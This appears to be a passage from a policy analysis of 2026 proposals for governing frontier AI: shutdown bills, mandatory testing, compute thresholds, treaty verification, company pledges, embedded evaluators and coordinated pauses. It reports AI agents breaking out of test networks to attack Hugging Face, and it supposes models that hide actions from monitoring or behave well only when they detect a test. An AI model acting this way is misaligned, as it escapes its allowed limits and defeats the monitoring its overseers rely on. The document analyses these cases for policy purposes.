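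The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is aimed at. The Cato Institute wants federal law to override the states because conflicting rules are costly. But Californians could have less protection for a while than they do now, because the clause has no later start date and would apparently apply at once, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety framework. The audits would come later still, possibly 18 months or more after the law passed.

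The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Lau and colleagues say Trahan's revised version would override only less strict state laws, which would largely remove this problem.

### Testing on the model of aviation

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each model above some level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or an authorised private body. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release.

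The imagined model fails a test in one of those four areas, so the government could stop its release. But the essay gives no deadlines, and a week is very little time for an outside body to repeat the test and an official to decide. The power also applies to deployment, and if that means release to customers, the company could keep using the blocked model for its own research. The Hugging Face attack began with a model that had no customers.

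The comparison with aircraft is limited because passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a wing. Engineers mostly know why planes crash, and a wing that holds in a test will hold in the air, but a model may behave well because it has detected the test. Failing a test is still a good reason to stop. Amodei's restriction to four risks protects companies from officials who dislike a model for political reasons, but Congress might have to pass another law if a fifth danger appeared.

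A 2025 Senate bill would make the Department of Energy responsible for AI testing. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, the department would have 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Auditors would not have to compete for clients, but the department would have to find the same scarce experts that the government's existing testing centre can't afford.

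### Orders to switch a model off

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from very large AI systems to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident", such as a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

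The imagined model hid its actions from monitoring during a test, and the bill counts only what happens outside tests, so the Secretary couldn't stop its release. If the model did the same thing while working for a customer a week later, the Secretary could issue an order, and the company would have 15 days to report the incident. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which sounds more preventive than the bill's text. The kill switch would also be useless against a model whose weights the developer had published.

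The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a stronger power, to suspend a model's release, development or internal use before the model had harmed anyone. A provisional order could take effect immediately, without notice in urgent cases, and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. In the imagined case, the Secretary could stop the release on the day the auditor reported, but would not be required to.

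The fine for breaking a shutdown order would be up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. For a company with revenue of $100 million a day, that is 10% or 20% of revenue. The fine for evading the audit rules would be $1 million a day for each violation, or only 1% of that company's revenue.

The FRONTIER Act falls well short of the Cato Institute's demand that officials persuade a judge before they shut down a model. Courts could review a provisional order only after the Secretary had issued a final one, unless somebody challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. The Act's central term, "imminent catastrophic risk", is also vague. It means a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, so the risk has to be imminent but the harm could be years away.

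The bill would provide some protection against abuse by making its procedure the only lawful way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. An official with other motives could still claim a different reason, such as export control. A reasonable compromise would let an order take effect at once but expire after about five days unless a judge extended it. The order could then stop an imminent release, but without a judge's extension it would be too short to punish a company for its politics.

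Some legislators would rely more on lawsuits. Crowell & Moring lists two bills, one from Senators Hawley and Murphy and one from Trahan, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Neither bill would block a release after a failed test, but the result would be damaging evidence in court, so a cautious company might delay the release and a less cautious one might stop running such tests. Lawsuits also can't recover more than a company owns, which limits how well liability can deter a catastrophe.

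### A pause, then a ban

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose halting advanced AI development before writing the rules for it. Under their bill, as The Standard describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that used 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and superintelligence would remain banned. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

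During the pause, the imagined company could not have trained its model. Afterwards it would have to ask the department, which could refuse.

Delay in Washington would mean fewer safeguards under the other proposals, but no new frontier models under this one. The companies would therefore want the department to start work quickly and to write easy rules. The public would lose any benefits of the delayed models, and a literal ban on modifying systems would also prevent safety repairs.

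A law that carries prison sentences needs a definition that developers can apply beforehand. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, included any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to The Standard, the bill as introduced requires a system to surpass people in most fields, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Experts could argue for years about either definition. The limit of 10^25 operations is much clearer, and the EU's AI Act already uses it to decide which general-purpose models are subject to extra rules.

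The most common objection is that China would carry on. Sanders answered it in an Associated Press interview by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The American pause would not depend on those agreements, so if China didn't follow, the United States would bear the disadvantages of stopping without gaining much safety.

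### Which rules would age fastest

The table sets the proposals side by side. None of the federal bills in it had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | In the imagined week | How officials update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Its own choice | Nothing required | The president amends the order |
| Conditional rule | Legislators, in advance | A failed test | Model isolated from Monday | An agency replaces the test |
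| FRONTIER Act | Auditor, then Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent risk | Possible order within days | Computing threshold can only rise |
| Amodei's proposal | Government, advised by testers | A failed test for one of four risks | Release can be blocked, with no deadline | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | No order possible | Definitions revised every year |
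| Sanders–Casar bill | New department | 10^25 operations, or superintelligence | Model never trained, or needs approval | Threshold adjusted every year |

Computing power is a popular trigger because a developer knows it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. But computing power becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Suppose the amount needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. In two years, developers could build the imagined model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. That would still be above the Sanders–Casar threshold but well below the one in the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover the model. DeepSeek's cheaply trained model exposed the same weakness in California's vetoed bill.

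The AI Kill Switch Act would instead cover systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million to rent. If rental prices halve, a developer can use twice as many operations without being covered. But officials would have to review the definition every year and could broaden or narrow it.

### What inspectors can see

Agreements between states depend on whether each can check what the other is doing. The nuclear treaty Sanders has in mind was easier to verify, because inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. The closest equivalent for AI is counting chips. The number of operations a data centre can perform is

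operations = chips × speed × share of speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. If chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, 100,000 of them would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days and 10^25 in less than three. A site with a tenth as many chips would need 29 days to reach 10^25, so a treaty with the lower limit would have to cover many more sites.

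Satellites can find the largest data centres, their electricity use shows roughly how heavily they are being used, and few companies make the most advanced chips. Tracking chips after their sale is becoming easier too. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia announced new measures in November, including a requirement that some cloud providers abroad verify where its chips are.

Such checks can establish how large a model a site *could* train, but not whether the chips were used that month to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, or who was renting them. They also reveal nothing about better training methods, or about copies of a model that somebody has already stolen.

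In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could rerun short, randomly chosen parts of the training and see whether the results matched. If 5% of the records were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one. The method can't find undeclared data centres, but it might satisfy China's objection to inspectors examining confidential models if the training were rerun on machines both sides trusted.

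### An agency, a treaty or a hotline

An international inspection agency could do this checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material and reports violations, but it can't force a country to stop. A similar agency for AI could confirm that a country's declared data centres stayed below a limit. It would learn about the failed test in the imagined case only if governments had also agreed to share test results.

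A treaty would supply the limit and, ideally, a penalty for breaking it. If it capped training at 10^26 operations, the imagined model would be illegal as soon as its training exceeded the cap, regardless of its test results. However, one country could obey while another cheats in secret. Verification reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, so a cap is safer if a small hidden site can't produce a decisive lead. This was easier to ensure with missiles than it will be with software that improves every few months.

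Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips, adopt compatible safety standards and deny chips to adversaries, and other countries could join if they met the standards. Denying chips is a penalty that doesn't require China's consent. But China might see the coalition as an attempt to contain it and race harder. Amodei hopes that the benefits of membership will eventually attract almost every country. For that to work, Beijing would have to believe that changing its conduct would get it the chips.

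A crisis channel requires much less of governments. Suppose the company releases the model anyway, and two days later the model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing might take this for an American attack. If American officials called within hours, they could explain what had happened and tell Chinese engineers how to recognise the model's activity. The channel would not prevent the break-in, and Chinese officials might suspect the call was a cover story. Sharing technical evidence that both sides could check would make the explanation more credible.

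### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a first step towards a channel for AI incidents. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced such a channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. A day later, China called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that it valued Washington's use of the American term. The next exchange was due by November.

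Talks and a hotline don't limit what either country builds. They could still prepare for a limit if experts from both sides tested ways to verify chips and training. These tests would not commit either government to anything.

The hotline also depends on domestic law, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that an American company hasn't reported. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the company 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours. Even 72 hours would be a long time for Beijing not to know who had attacked a hospital.

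## What companies, workers and civil society can commit to

A company can promise to report incidents within hours without waiting for Congress. AI companies and their employees made many pledges and appeals in 2026, and what happened to earlier ones helps readers judge which of the 2026 ones will last.

### Promises from 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to rate each company on public evidence that it had kept its commitments. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

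The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero. A low score therefore means that outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its commitments, not that it broke them. A high score offers little reassurance either, since the top-scoring company's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year later.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones. Both changes are what the racing game would predict. The right to revise a promise is useful when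 a rule turns out to be pointless, but a promise provides little assurance if the company can revise it as soon as it becomes burdensome.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter warning that AI development might accelerate until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

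The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask any company to slow down now, say what would justify a slowdown, or promise to do anything themselves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this restraint is why so many people signed. He also quotes Nate Soares, who complains that the letter plays down the danger. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising better commutes.

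One count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed the letter at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Signing also took less courage because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore better evidence of companies' willingness to accept limits that also bind their rivals than of employees' ability to restrain their employers.

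Employees have more power when they threaten to leave, because a developer can't quickly replace its researchers. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within five days.

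Neither case is wholly encouraging for people who want safer AI. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and OpenAI's staff used their power against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. But a similar threat from staff over a specific safety measure, such as isolating test machines, would put far more pressure on a company than a letter its managers have approved.

### Pauses that companies chose

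Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past network controls on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work with its most capable models. Anthropic made smaller changes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

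These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without an agreement with its rivals, which the simplest version of the racing game does not predict. But each company acted mainly after its own incidents and decided for itself how much to stop and when to resume.

Nolan writes that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at its "critical" danger level until it could build better controls. The pledge did not require anyone outside the company to agree that those controls were good enough. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, and it began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. OpenAI had concluded that its new controls were good enough, and it may have been right.

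### Letting outsiders in

In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside companies, coordination between companies on their pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

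On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord extended the idea of outside checks to companies that had not made Amodei's pledge. Trump calls it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they can publish.

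Some of the evaluators have since started work. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
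| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed questions about whether models try to escape control | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
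| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but on more limited terms.

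OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

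In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they don't fulfil the promise.

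The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit on Transluce's work, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found a similar danger, it would tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not learn about it from Transluce's report.

Even limited access can change what outsiders know. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which began before the September pledge, included a check of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research had already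 been crossed. Outsiders with only the public report would have found it much harder to challenge Anthropic's judgement.

The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still limit what outsiders can check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a good reason to keep the details from other developers, but a government testing body could read the full version in confidence.

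Money can also compromise an evaluator. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

### Pausing together

Evaluators could also help several developers stop at once. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed an early design for this, with five steps:

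1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the danger, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

In July 2026, such a scheme would have required Anthropic and Google to stop similar agent tests once OpenAI reported the attack. They would then have checked their own networks before resuming. But the scheme can't start until somebody notices a failure. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July dated back to April. If Anthropic had detected and shared them at the time, OpenAI would have had about three months to check its test network.

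Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another to pause, or let one shared auditor test all their models and pause whenever a model fails. The law could also require them to pause.

The second and third versions could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A good motive may not help. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. A temporary pause after a failed test is narrower than the engineers' ban, so a court might treat it more leniently, but company lawyers would still worry about the legal risk.

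The first version avoids most of this risk because each developer decides alone, but that also leaves each developer with little assurance that its rivals will stop. Companies that want an agreement could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge their plan, or ask Congress for an exemption. A legal duty to pause would solve the antitrust problem entirely, but it would need a new law. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, so employees and executives would face much less legal risk by signing "Pacing the Frontier" than by agreeing to slow down.

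### What other groups can add

Insurers can give AI developers a financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover against damage by its agents, and the chance of a full payout is 2% a year. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year. If isolating test machines halves the risk, the insurer can charge $10 million less, and the developer saves money as long as the isolation costs less than that. The insurer could also refuse to cover developers who don't isolate their test machines.

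Insurance can help reduce AI risk only where insurers can measure and afford the losses. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers do less to reduce risk than people often assume. Many prefer not to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude damage from generative AI. Nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress therefore promised up to $500 million more in 1957 and capped the industry's liability. Insurers are likewise unlikely to replace regulators for AI catastrophes.

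Unions have already won binding limits on the use of AI. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, studios can't credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and must tell writers if any material they are given came from AI. The union can take a studio to arbitration for breaking these rules. The major studios negotiated together, so agreeing didn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, and American antitrust law largely exempts this kind of bargaining. The exemption covers wages, hours and working conditions, so a union of AI researchers could probably bargain over protection for staff who raise safety concerns, but might not be able to bargain over how fast all developers train their models.

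Scientists once voluntarily paused a promising line of research. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed safety rules in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health then attached binding rules to its research grants. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models, but no leading developer announced one. Most of the biologists depended on public money, and they had few commercial rivals.

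Experts can also influence laws by agreeing on an assessment. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024, he asked experts for advice. In June 2025, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The state senator behind the vetoed bill amended his new bill, SB 53, to reflect their advice, and Newsom signed it that September.

Economists and religious leaders have also issued appeals, including the economists' statement "We Must Act Now" and an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. These appeals cannot bind AI developers, so any effect has to come through people who can. This may take a long time, as Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour, *Rerum Novarum*, encouraged Catholic trade unions, but they grew over decades.

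Citizens' assemblies can influence decisions faster if a government has agreed to respond to them. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its abortion law in 2016. They recommended reform, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018. An assembly on AI could likewise reduce the political risk of making a difficult decision, such as whether to accept slower progress in medicine in return for more safety testing.

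### What makes a pledge binding

A pledge is hard to escape if it states a precise duty, outsiders can check whether it is kept, breaking it has consequences, and rivals have the same duty. The table compares some of the pledges on these four conditions.

| Pledge | Precise duty | Outside check | Cost of breaking it | Rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Mostly not | Researchers using public information | Bad publicity | 16 companies, voluntarily |
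| Anthropic's former promise to pause | Partly | Little | Bad publicity | No |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Mostly | METR can report obstruction | Bad publicity | No |
| White House accord of 2026 | Mostly not | Auditors, on terms the companies negotiate | Bad publicity | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Hollywood writers' contract | Yes | The union and arbitrators | Arbitration | All major studios |

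The AI pledges are weakest on the cost of breaking them. A company could deposit money with a trustee and lose it after a breach, like the bond Mengesha proposes for safety triggers. The deposit has to be large enough that

chance of detection × deposit > gain from breaking the pledge

If a developer could earn $500 million by releasing a model early, and evaluators would detect half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $1 billion. Better access for evaluators would reduce the sum needed.

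The law can sometimes penalise a broken promise too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy settlement. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an investigation of AI developers. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts have yet to test these claims. A broken promise to report incidents within 24 hours would be easier to prove than a broken promise to develop AI responsibly.

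A reporting pledge is also the easiest pledge to extend to rivals. Developers could agree to notify one another and the government within 24 hours whenever an AI agent reaches a computer outside its test. The agreement could take effect once four developers had signed and paid a deposit. It would carry much less antitrust risk than a joint pause because it would not limit what anyone builds or sells. Prompt notice would also allow Washington to inform Beijing while the incident was still under way.
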